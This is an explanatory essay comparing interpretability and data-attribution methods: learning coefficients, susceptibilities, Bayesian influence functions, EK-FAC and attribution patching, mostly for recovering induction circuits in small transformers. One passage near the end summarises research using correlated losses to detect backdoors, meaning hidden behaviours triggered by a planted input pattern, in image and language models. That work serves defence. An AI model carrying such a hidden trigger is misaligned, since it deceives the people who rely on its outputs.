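Baker and colleagues built susceptibilities on the same sampler and local posterior as the learning coefficient, and tested them on a transformer that researchers had already studied with that coefficient. Those researchers may therefore have already found some of what susceptibilities recover. How much susceptibilities add depends on whether we compare them with the single coefficient for the whole model or with the refined version, which has a separate coefficient for each head.

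### Training stages in a single curve

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the whole-model coefficient throughout training and used plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into stages. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve of estimates and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of the step number was close to zero.

The idea comes from Bayesian learning. Given $n$ examples, the posterior puts most of its probability near the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

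$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The first solution has the lower free energy once $0.001n$ exceeds $10 \log n$, at about 117,000 examples. The posterior then moves to it quickly and the coefficient jumps. Between such moves, the coefficient should stay level. Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy, because ordinary training is not Bayesian learning.

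They found five stages and used other measurements to see what the model was learning in each.

| Steps | What the model was learning |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Use of position, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model makes better use of context |
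| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Around step 900, the model's loss at predicting the next token from the current one alone was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Until then, removing the vectors that encode each token's position had almost no effect on the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss. In the fourth stage, the loss at the 500th token fell relative to the loss at the 50th, as expected when a model learns to copy from earlier text.

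The plateaus therefore correspond to real changes in the model, and finding them doesn't require knowing what an induction head is. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which used different random seeds. But the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Estimates late in training were noisy, and in three of the five runs the last stage split further.

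A plateau also doesn't mark the beginning of a circuit. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to compose with each other during the second stage, thousands of steps before either type had its final attention pattern. The coefficient fell in the third stage, so by this measure the model became simpler while the induction circuit was forming. The usual account of Bayesian learning describes increases in the coefficient, and Hoogland and colleagues call the decreases an open problem.

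### Why the whole-model coefficient cannot identify a head

Suppose a model has two heads with one weight each, and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^4$. A weight that appears as a square adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, and one that appears as a fourth power adds 1/4, so the total is 3/4. If training changes the loss to $w_1^4 + w_2^2$, the heads have swapped roles but the total is still 3/4. If the total rises to 1, one head has become more complex, but we can't tell which from the total.

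Measuring each weight's coefficient while the other weight is frozen reveals the swap. The values are 1/2 and 1/4 before the swap, and 1/4 and 1/2 after it. In a real transformer the heads interact, so their separate coefficients need not add up to the total, but the reason for measuring them separately is the same.

Hoogland and colleagues therefore needed attention and composition scores to find the heads that changed in each stage. Susceptibilities do better here, since their second principal component picks out the heads of the induction circuit. But much of that advantage comes from measuring one head at a time. A susceptibility computed for the whole model could not identify a head either, so the refined learning coefficient is the fairer comparison.

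### One curve for each head

Wang and colleagues estimated the refined coefficient of all sixteen heads throughout training. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves without using head labels, using K-means, an algorithm that sorts curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve is close to its group's average.

The groups matched the head types that Wang and colleagues had established from attention and ablation. For example, the curves of the induction heads differed from those of the layer 1 multigram heads in height, in shape and in when they turned. The researchers chose the number of groups, which left some room to pick a favourable one, but they also checked that the groups still made sense when there were more of them.

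In layer 1, heads with higher final coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which Wang and colleagues counted from the tokens most affected by ablation. Heads with lower coefficients followed simpler rules, such as copying a repeated token or matching brackets. We would expect this if the coefficient measures how much information a head's weights contain.

One weakness is that the method needs measurements from throughout training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. On ordinary training data, the two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient, and we can't tell what a head does from a single number.

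### Changing the data to code

Wang and colleagues then measured each head's coefficient on code from GitHub. Code constantly repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on the training data. They also expected lower coefficients for heads that had memorised sequences uncommon in code, and both predictions were correct.

Changing the data also separated the two induction heads, with 1:6 well above 1:7. Head 1:6 was therefore described as specialised to code.

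The code curves also suggested that the heads formed at different times, because the curve for 1:6 peaked several thousand steps after the one for 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed one induction head at a time and measured how much the model still benefited from context. With either head removed, the improvement from context appeared when the other head's curve peaked. Baker and colleagues report no comparable difference in timing between the two heads.

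### A circuit found with the refined coefficient

Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficient to look for structure that nobody had described. They trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data distribution. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers, so a head's coefficient on this distribution should reflect how much information the head encodes about simple multigrams.

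In the third stage, these coefficients began to fall for the layer 0 multigram heads but rose for the layer 1 heads. The layer 1 coefficients also began to fall in the last stage, though less sharply. The fall in layer 0 was surprising because ablation indicated that the multigram heads there were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads were ceasing to predict some simple sequences and starting to support the layer 1 heads on harder ones.

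Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences with brackets. They replaced the output of the layer 0 multigram heads only where it feeds into head 1:5, the clearest bracket-matcher. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers had also begun to rise again in the fourth stage. They call this group of heads the multigram circuit.

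So the refined coefficient helped find a new circuit, and a direct intervention supported part of the explanation. Susceptibilities have not produced an equally strong result in this model. They recovered a circuit that was already known, and nobody has traced the spacing fin to particular heads.

### A susceptibility as a rate of change

Write $\hat\lambda(q, c)$ for the estimated coefficient of component $c$ on data $q$. If we mix a small proportion $\delta h$ of new data into $q$ to get $q_{\delta h}$, Baker and colleagues relate the susceptibility to the resulting change in the coefficient:

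$$\chi \approx \frac{1}{(n\beta)^2}\,\frac{\hat\lambda(q_{\delta h}, c) - \hat\lambda(q, c)}{\delta h}.$$

One factor of $1/n\beta$ comes from the definition of a susceptibility, and the other comes from the coefficient being $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss. With $n\beta = 30$, a susceptibility of 0.01 would correspond to a coefficient that initially rises by 9 per unit of $h$, or by about 0.9 when new data make up a tenth of the mixture.

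The relation is only approximate, partly because a real mixture has a finite $\delta h$, whereas a susceptibility is the response to an infinitesimal change. The theory also requires the trained weights to be a minimum of the loss on the new data, and they may not be. Baker and colleagues use small mixtures partly to reduce this problem. Their published estimator also involves draws in which the whole network's weights vary, while a single head's coefficient does not.

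The most important difference is that the coefficient measures the loss on the *mixture*, not on the original data. Applying the product rule to the estimate of the coefficient, with only the head's weights moving, gives

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh}\Big|_{h=0} = n\beta\big[\langle\Delta L\rangle - \Delta L(w^*)\big] + (n\beta)^2\chi.$$

The first term appears because the data shift changes the loss we measure, and the second because the shift changes which parameters are probable. The susceptibility contains only the second effect, and the first can be large enough to reverse the sign.

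For example, suppose a head has one weight $v$, measured from its trained value. Its loss is $5v^2$ on the training data and $10v^2$ on code, so the weight matters twice as much on code. With the settings Baker and colleagues used ($n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$), the variance of $v$ is 1/600, the first term is 0.25, and the second is −0.125.

The coefficient therefore rises at a rate of 0.125, while the susceptibility is negative. The coefficient rises because the data now constrain the weight more tightly relative to the localisation penalty. The susceptibility is negative because the extra code keeps the weight closer to its trained value, which lowers the average loss on the original data.

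Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads had higher coefficients on code. This doesn't imply that these heads have positive susceptibilities to code, which Baker and colleagues would interpret as suppression. We would expect positive susceptibilities if a susceptibility were simply a rate of change, but the example shows that a head can have a rising coefficient and still express the new data, so we can't infer the sign of one measure from the sign of the other.

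### What the derivative adds

A susceptibility links a head to particular tokens. Baker and colleagues used this to study why head 0:1 had a much more negative susceptibility to GitHub code than head 0:0. In a sample of about 163,000 tokens, the negative values for 0:1 added up to a total about 60,000 larger in magnitude than those for 0:0. Spaces accounted for about 17,000 of that difference, with an average value of −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. A single refined coefficient for GitHub code would not show where the difference came from.

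However, the forum post *Interpreting Complexity* measures a learning coefficient for individual inputs by averaging the rise in each input's loss over the sampler's draws. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits from a training set in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The mislabelled images had clearly higher coefficients, as expected if the network had to memorise each one. In a network trained on the correct labels, an input's initial loss didn't predict its coefficient, so the coefficient doesn't just measure how difficult an image is for the network.

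The experiment involved whole networks rather than heads, and not language models. But it shows that susceptibilities are not the only source of information about single inputs. A susceptibility adds the *covariance* between the loss on an input and the overall loss, which the input's average rise in loss doesn't capture. Two tokens with the same average rise can have different covariances if the loss on one rises when the head's overall performance worsens and the loss on the other rises at unrelated times.

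Susceptibilities are covariances, so they can also be positive or negative, while the average rise in a token's loss is usually positive because moving away from the trained weights usually harms predictions. One principal component of the susceptibilities can therefore give induction tokens and word endings opposite signs, and do the same for the induction heads and the multigram heads. The sign still has to be interpreted carefully, because it depends on comparison with the average token and, for the induction circuit, with the other heads.

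Finally, susceptibilities separated the induction heads at a single checkpoint, while Wang and colleagues needed learning coefficient curves from the whole of training. This helps anyone who has only a finished model. But the comparison is uneven, because a head's column in the response matrix contained about 260,000 token values, while its learning coefficient at one checkpoint is a single number and would be expected to distinguish heads less well.

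The susceptibility analysis that covers 29 checkpoints is the closest match to the method of Wang and colleagues. Its second component contrasted head 0:1 with the six multigram heads of layer 1, but the two induction heads stood out strongly only in the third component. So when both methods used the training history, susceptibilities did not separate the head types more clearly than the refined learning coefficient did.

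### What the derivative loses

A learning coefficient has an absolute scale, so even if the estimates are inaccurate, we can ask which of two heads is more complex. A susceptibility of zero means only that a head's average loss doesn't respond to the particular shift being tested, and the head could still be complex or important.

Once each head's susceptibilities are standardised, the response matrix can't show whether one head contains more information than another either.

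Comparisons between datasets are also unreliable because the units of $h$ are arbitrary. For example, web text already makes up about 18% of the Pile, so a head can have a small susceptibility to it just because the data hardly changed.

Opposite responses can also cancel. For head 0:0 on web text, the positive and negative per-token values each summed to roughly 130,000 in magnitude, so the average over the whole dataset was close to zero even though the head responded to many individual tokens. Refined coefficients avoid the arbitrary units, but a coefficient measured on code is unreliable if the trained weights are far from a minimum of the loss on code.

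### The measures side by side

| | Whole-model coefficient | Refined coefficient | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| When structure forms | Five stages of training | Separate curve for each head | Changes match the known timing |
| Which heads | None identified | Groups match the head types | Induction circuit in the second component |
| Which data | Only if measured on chosen datasets | Chosen datasets, such as code | Datasets and single tokens |
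| Sign | None for a data pattern | Higher or lower on new data | Expression or suppression, relative to an average |
| Checkpoints needed | Many | Many for confident grouping | One |
| Cost | One sampling run per checkpoint | One run per head, dataset and checkpoint | One run per head and checkpoint, plus one for the whole model |

The amounts of compute used are closer than they may appear from the table. The whole-model learning coefficient took about 200 GPU hours for one model across all its checkpoints, with 20 chains at each. The dataset susceptibilities also took about 200 GPU hours, at 29 checkpoints with only four chains per head. The per-token susceptibilities took about the same for each model at a single checkpoint. Because the settings differ, these figures don't show that one measure inherently needs less compute.

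The number of datasets matters more. To measure a refined coefficient on new data, Wang and colleagues ran the sampler on those data. With 16 heads, 13 datasets and 100 draws, that would take 20,800 sampling steps, each using about as much compute as a training step. By the earlier estimate, susceptibilities to the same datasets take about as much compute as 8,500 training steps, because each head's draws can be reused for every dataset. If we only need the coefficients on the original training data, 1,600 sampling steps are enough.

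Susceptibilities therefore reveal much more than the whole-model coefficient about where a structure is and which data it responds to, but they have no demonstrated advantage in showing when it forms. The comparison with the refined coefficient is closer. Susceptibilities connect heads to tokens in one analysis and need only one checkpoint. The refined coefficient measures complexity, dates the two induction heads separately and has helped to find a previously unknown circuit.

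### A fair test

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues score susceptibilities and the learning coefficient against the same labels. The published comparisons use different data, checkpoints and methods of analysis for each measure, so they can't show which one recovers a circuit better.

A fairer test could compute the learning coefficient and the susceptibilities from the same draws. For each head, researchers would record the loss on the same tokens at every draw, as Baker and colleagues already do. The average rise in a token's loss, multiplied by $n\beta$, gives a coefficient for that head and token. The covariance of the token's loss with the overall loss gives the susceptibility. The result is two tables of the same size, with almost no extra computation.

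The researchers would then standardise both tables and apply principal component analysis to each, having decided in advance which components count. They could score each table by how well it separates the known previous-token and induction heads in all four models, leaving out the current-token heads because their role is uncertain. The test should also be blind and include the control for rare pairs suggested earlier.

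Repeating the comparison over many checkpoints would show whether the refined coefficient does as well as susceptibilities when its values throughout training are included. If the averages recovered the circuit as well as the covariances did, measuring the response to a data shift would add little to circuit recovery. The test would have to use the component covariance alone, because the published susceptibility estimator also contains the average change in each token's loss, and susceptibilities might otherwise succeed because of the averages they are being compared with.

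## How do these measures compare with gradient-based attribution?

Researchers already have tools that trace a model's behavior to its causes with less computation than susceptibilities or Bayesian influence functions need, and most of them use gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a number, such as the loss on one token, changes as each weight or activation changes. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates, while sampling the local posterior takes hundreds of passes.

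Bayesian influence functions (BIFs) are most naturally compared with classical influence functions, because researchers use both to find out which training data mattered for a prediction. Susceptibilities are most naturally compared with attribution patching, because researchers use both to find out which part of the network mattered.

### Gradient, inverse Hessian, gradient

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose the trained weights are at a minimum of the total training loss, which has the Hessian $H$. If we give example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the loss now has a slope $\epsilon\nabla\ell_i$ at the old minimum. The weights must move until the curvature cancels this slope, which takes a step of $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. Multiplying the step by the gradient of another example's loss and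 dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j) = -\nabla\ell_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla\ell_i.$$

As with the BIF, a negative value means that giving example $i$ more weight lowers the loss on example $j$. For a model with one parameter, a curvature of 100 and gradients of 2 and 3, the influence is −0.06. If the curvature is 1, the same gradients give −6, because the parameter moves 100 times as far before the curvature cancels the extra gradient from example $i$.

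If the training loss is $w_1^2$, it is flat along $w_2$, so nothing limits how far $w_2$ moves. An example with any slope along $w_2$ then has infinite influence, and the Hessian has no inverse. Nearly flat directions make the answer unstable, since an error that changes a curvature from 0.001 to 0.002 halves that direction's contribution. Trained networks have many such directions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, these networks are also rarely at an exact minimum, and the original formula performs poorly on them in practice.

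The usual remedy is damping, which replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H + \gamma I$, so that a flat direction has a curvature of $\gamma$ instead of zero. This has the same effect as adding $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$ to the loss, the same penalty that keeps the local posterior near the trained weights. To remove negative curvature as well, researchers replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature for common losses.

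The formula was originally meant to estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining. With these repairs, it instead estimates where the weights would settle if they had to fit the altered data while staying near their old values. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites this shift as one of several theoretical reasons to doubt influence functions in language models.

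### How EK-FAC avoids the full Hessian

Even a damped Hessian is too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The leading approximation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), ignores how layers interact. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of the weight's input and the error signal at its output. If inputs and error signals vary independently, EK-FAC needs only two matrices with a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, and inverting both gives the inverse for the whole layer. A final step uses data to correct the size of the curvature along each resulting axis.

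EK-FAC's independence assumption is only approximately true, so some error remains no matter how much data one uses to fit the matrices. EK-FAC also works only for linear and convolutional layers.

Simpler methods use less information about curvature, or none. GradSim drops the Hessian and takes the product of the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, then corrects for curvature in the smaller space.

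### A quadratic loss shows what each measure contains

Kreer and colleagues show that, near a well-behaved minimum, the main term of the local BIF is a damped version of the classical influence function. A model with one weight is enough to explain why and to extend the comparison to susceptibilities. The extension is a new, unpublished calculation.

Let $w$ be the distance from the trained value and $aw^2/2$ the rise in overall loss. The local posterior is then a bell curve with variance

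$$s = \frac{1}{n\beta a + \gamma}.$$

Suppose two tokens have losses $gw + bw^2/2$ and $g'w + b'w^2/2$, apart from constants. Their slopes at $w = 0$, $g$ and $g'$, need not be zero, because training only makes the *average* slope zero, and the slopes for individual tokens can still have opposite signs.

For this bell curve, $w$ has variance $s$, $w^2$ has variance $2s^2$, and the two are uncorrelated. The influence between the tokens and the susceptibility for the first token are therefore

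$$\mathrm{BIF} = -\Big(gg's + \tfrac{1}{2}bb's^2\Big), \qquad \chi = -\tfrac{1}{2}a(b-a)s^2.$$

The first term of the BIF is $-gg'/(n\beta a + \gamma)$, minus the product of two gradients divided by a damped curvature. The second term, which the classical formula leaves out, is a product of curvatures.

The susceptibility has no gradient term because its observable, the overall loss, has no slope at the minimum. The overall loss and a token's loss therefore vary together only through their curvatures. The susceptibility is negative when the token's loss curves more sharply than the average token's.

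For a numerical example, take $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, the settings that Baker and colleagues used and *Patterning* kept. Let $a = 2$, $b = b' = 6$ and $g = g' = 0.5$. The variance is $1/360$, and

| Measure | Gradient part | Curvature part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIF | −0.00069 | −0.00014 | −0.00083 |
| Susceptibility | 0 | −0.000031 | −0.000031 |

The difference in size means little because researchers usually standardise both measures. The more important difference is that they depend on different properties of the token. If the first token's curvature were 2, the same as the average, its susceptibility would be zero, but its influence on the second token would still be about −0.00074.

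The result for susceptibilities depends heavily on the weight being at the minimum. If the overall loss has a slope of 0.03 at the trained value, this adds a gradient term of about −0.000032, as large in magnitude as the curvature term. A slope that small is plausible at a checkpoint from the middle of training. A cubic term in the overall loss, which makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, also makes the susceptibility depend on the token's gradient. The resulting term is proportional to $s^2$, like the curvature term. The BIF's gradient term is proportional to $s$, so these corrections affect the BIF less when $s$ is small.

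Real heads also have many weights, and the products of gradients can be positive in some directions and negative in others, so they may largely cancel. Curvatures near a minimum are mostly positive, so their products tend to add up. The curvature part could therefore make up a larger share of a BIF in a real network than in this example.

The calculation uses the component covariance for the susceptibility and omits the published estimator's extra term. When the loss is exactly quadratic around its minimum, that term also contains only curvatures, so including it would not bring back the gradient.

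### The retraining test on images

A BIF and a classical influence function both predict the effect of changing the training data, so the most direct test is to change the data and retrain. The linear datamodelling score does this with random subsets of the training set. For each subset, the sum of its examples' influences on a query gives a predicted loss for that query, and retraining on the subset gives the actual loss. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 is perfect agreement.

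Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, using a network with about 2 million parameters. They retrained the network 100 times and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and varied the number of training images scored and the share of them in each subset.

The BIF and EK-FAC had similar scores throughout. EK-FAC did slightly better when there were many images to score, though within the margin of error, and the BIF did slightly better when there were few. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, though TRAK was at a disadvantage because it normally averages over several trained models and here had only one. The BIF scores barely depended on the sampling settings, as long as the sampler had time to settle.

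This is good evidence that the BIF can match EK-FAC on a small image model, but it doesn't show that the BIF's higher-order terms help. Kreer and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to these terms may explain the BIF's lead on small sets, but acknowledge that errors in EK-FAC's approximation could explain it equally well.

The score itself also varied a lot between seeds, while the methods mostly agreed with each other within a seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions do not really capture the effect of individual examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes one source of such noise. Training twice on the same subset gives different models, and because all queries share each training run, their errors are correlated, so 10,000 queries provide far fewer than 10,000 independent checks.

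It is also not certain which score Kreer and colleagues used. The standard definition, given in *FrED* (2026), compares predictions with results across subsets for a single query. The formula they print instead makes the comparison across queries for a single subset. Suppose image A has losses of 1.0 and 1.1 after training on two subsets, and image B has losses of 3.0 and 2.9. A method that always predicts a higher loss for B would score perfectly under the printed formula, even if it could not predict which subset was better for either image. All four methods faced the same test, so their ranking is still informative, but under that formula a good score could partly reflect predicting which images are hard.

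### A language model on which the BIF loses

Kreer and colleagues ran a second retraining test on Pythia-14M. They fine-tuned the model 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and used 256 other sequences as queries.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and also scored below GradSim, which ignores curvature. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 subsets, the gap between the BIF and EK-FAC is more than six standard errors. The comparison also favored the BIF, because 0.110 was its best result in a wide search over sampling settings.

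Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, and the quadratic calculation gives this some support. They used $n\beta = 800$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$, so the penalty dominates in any direction where the curvature of the average loss is well below 62.5. In those directions the variance is close to $1/\gamma$ whatever the curvature, and the main term of the BIF is the product of the gradients divided by $\gamma$, which is GradSim on a different scale. A perfectly sampled BIF should then have done about as well as GradSim, unless its higher-order terms made it worse.

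Differences in set-up could also contribute. Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights in their language experiments and scored correlations instead of covariances. One could test the sampler by computing the damped gradient formula for the same weights and the same $\gamma$. If the formula scored about 0.2, the sampling would be the likely cause.

So the only retraining evidence for language models favours the gradient-based methods. This is a serious gap, because the work on induction circuits concerns language models.

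### Similar tokens and opposite signs

The BIF has a clearer advantage in level of detail, because one set of draws gives an influence value for every pair of tokens. Two sequences of 150 tokens give 22,500 values. The usual EK-FAC calculation gives the influence of each training token on the whole query. Getting a value for every pair would require a separate gradient for each token, and a straightforward implementation would run out of memory.

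In Pythia-2.8B, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found that the losses of related tokens rise and fall together. "She" pairs with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". These pairs are easy to interpret, but no retraining experiment tests whether one token affects the other. Kreer and colleagues also report no comparison with a simpler measure of similarity, such as how close the tokens' vectors are, so we can't tell how much the sampling adds.

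The results were less convincing for whole passages. Kreer and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B a passage in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, then ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on it. Neither EK-FAC nor the BIF selected sequences with an obvious connection to the passage. The highest BIF scores came largely from identical or similar tokens, such as full stops, "to", and the pair "service" and "services". Repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes changed its results, while the BIF's results were more consistent even across different settings.

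For the image network Inception-v1, the BIF and EK-FAC often selected the same training pictures but sometimes disagreed about the sign of a picture's influence. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell lemons from oranges.

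Damping alone could produce this reversal. Suppose the lemon and orange gradients agree in a sharply curved direction, which separates fruit from other things, and oppose each other in a flatter one, which separates the two fruits. Let the curvatures be 100 and 1, and the gradient products 4 and −1. Without damping, the influence is

$$-\left(\frac{4}{100} - \frac{1}{1}\right) = 0.96,$$

so the orange is harmful. If we add 100 to each curvature, the influence becomes

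$$-\left(\frac{4}{200} - \frac{1}{101}\right) \approx -0.01,$$

and the orange is helpful. Kreer and colleagues used $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and $n\beta = 10$ for this network, which amounts to a damping of 100. The numbers in the example are invented, but they show that the two methods can disagree without higher-order terms or sampling errors. Before comparing a BIF with a classical influence function, one should match their damping.

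### Run time depends on what one counts

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF in the image experiments, but the BIF was faster for larger models. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on Pythia models of increasing size, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its curvature matrices, for which Kreer and colleagues used a million samples of text. Fitting time rises steeply with layer width, and for Pythia-2.8B the results took up 41 GiB of disk space. But each model needs only one fit, which can be reused for any number of queries.

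The BIF needs no initial fitting, but it repeats its forward passes at every draw. With 2,000 draws and 418 sequences, that comes to 836,000 passes. Searching a million training sequences for the same 18 queries would take the BIF about 2 billion passes. EK-FAC would score 18 million pairs, so it would probably be much faster once fitted. Kreer and colleagues list about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters among the BIF's current limits in their conference slides.

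The speed advantage is therefore real when there are few candidate sequences and the model is large. However, nobody checked whether the faster method was as accurate, because retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute.

### What other researchers found in 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the retraining benchmark. The nearest thing to outside support is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which applies BIFs to detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by something in the input. For example, an image network might label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane, or because someone has added a small checkerboard to it.

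To detect backdoors, Keenan and colleagues measured how strongly the loss on a new input correlated with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs. They expected weaker correlations when the network used the backdoor. On a standard benchmark covering seven attacks and four image datasets, their detector scored 0.93 on average, versus 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time.

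These results suggest that correlated losses contain information about which mechanism a network uses, not only which answer it gives. The experiments don't test predictions about retraining. All three researchers work at the University of Melbourne, where two of the BIF paper's authors are also based. Keenan and colleagues explain their results through the damped gradient approximation, so a classical influence function might detect the same backdoors.

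Other work from 2026 gives reasons for caution about the competing methods. Sindlinger and colleagues tested classical methods in a way that resembles looking for a known circuit. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property. They then took the test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions traced them back to the removed sentences.

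Results depended strongly on the property tested. In the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the right property for "there are" constructions with quantifiers, but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. But BM25, a search method that only matches words, found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

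Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "the boy hurt himself". So EK-FAC's agreement with the BIF doesn't establish that either method has identified the data responsible for the model's behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the BIF, but their design would suit it. One could remove repeated rare pairs from a corpus and test whether each method traces copying back to them.

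EK-FAC and the BIF are also both limited by normally examining one finished model, whereas other methods follow the optimiser's steps through training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that modelling the widely used AdamW optimiser correctly, rather than assuming a simpler one, improved agreement with retraining by 10% to over 300%. Kreer and colleagues did not include trajectory-based methods, so matching EK-FAC doesn't mean matching the best gradient-based attribution available.

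Trajectory methods are not a stable standard either. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that rankings of training data for 86-million-parameter models correlated at only 0.00 to 0.08 between random seeds, so an attribution that is accurate for one training run can give almost no information about another.

### Attribution patching finds components

Researchers find which parts of a network matter for a prediction by comparing two inputs that differ in a controlled way. For example, the model can copy "Art" to continue "Prior Art … Prior" but not "Later Art … Prior". Activation patching takes one head's output from the run on the first text, inserts it into the run on the second, and measures how far the probability of "Art" recovers. This tests causation directly, but it needs a separate forward pass for each head.

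Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. If $z$ is the head's output in the second run, $z + \delta$ its output in the first, and $M$ the log-probability of "Art", the estimate is

$$M(z+\delta) - M(z) \approx \nabla M(z)\cdot\delta.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all heads, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains.

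The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the head's output, but attention often doesn't respond linearly. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses saturated attention, where the weight on a position is so close to zero or one that small changes barely affect it. Suppose an induction head gives the first "Art" an attention weight of 0.001, and patching a previous-token head raises the matching score by 6.9. The weight rises to about 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate is an increase of only 0.007, about 70 times too small. Attribution patching could therefore underestimate previous-token heads, which affect copying mainly by changing where an induction head attends.

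Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between $z$ and $z + \delta$. With ten points, the calculation takes about ten times as long. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead correct for curvature, either all at once or in several steps along the same path. They measured the errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

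| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, numbers | 35.7% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | Too expensive | 3.5% |

In the names task, the model must predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the numbers task, it must complete a range of years with a later year. Both refinements help a lot with names but only slightly with facts. Computing integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task at the scale of Llama-3.1-8B.

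### Scores against known circuits

Large errors in the estimated effects don't always lead to the wrong circuit. To score recovery, Zhang and Wang ranked the heads by estimated effect, kept as many top heads as the known circuit contains, and counted how many were also among the same number of top heads under activation patching. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of 20 heads, and the curvature correction found all 20. Attribution patching missed one head because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4, which moved it from 7th place to 27th. On the numbers task in GPT-2, they compared only each method's top five heads with the top five from activation patching. Attribution patching matched 70.1% of them on average, and the multi-step correction matched 83.2%.

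The pattern is similar in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that attribution patching and full patching agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but their rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. The gradient-based method therefore identified the most important heads well but ranked the rest poorly.

These scores use activation patching as the ground truth, so they measure how well a method that needs less compute reproduces its results, and they cannot reveal errors in activation patching itself. Zhang and Wang cite two benchmarks that use other standards. InterpBench uses partly synthetic transformers built for evaluating such methods, and MIB measures how faithfully a recovered circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The choice of standard can change which method scores best. GIM, a method designed for tests of faithfulness,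 was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang measured its accuracy for individual components.

The evidence for susceptibilities is less precise. Their second component separates the right heads in four small models, but nobody has scored them on these benchmarks. They correlate very weakly with ablation, which gives no reason to expect close agreement with activation patching, although the response shared by all the heads may hide a relation.

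### A direct comparison on one circuit

Nobody appears to have compared susceptibilities with attribution patching on the same circuit. The four 3-million-parameter transformers would be a good place to start, because their previous-token and induction heads are already labelled and the models are small enough for exact activation patching.

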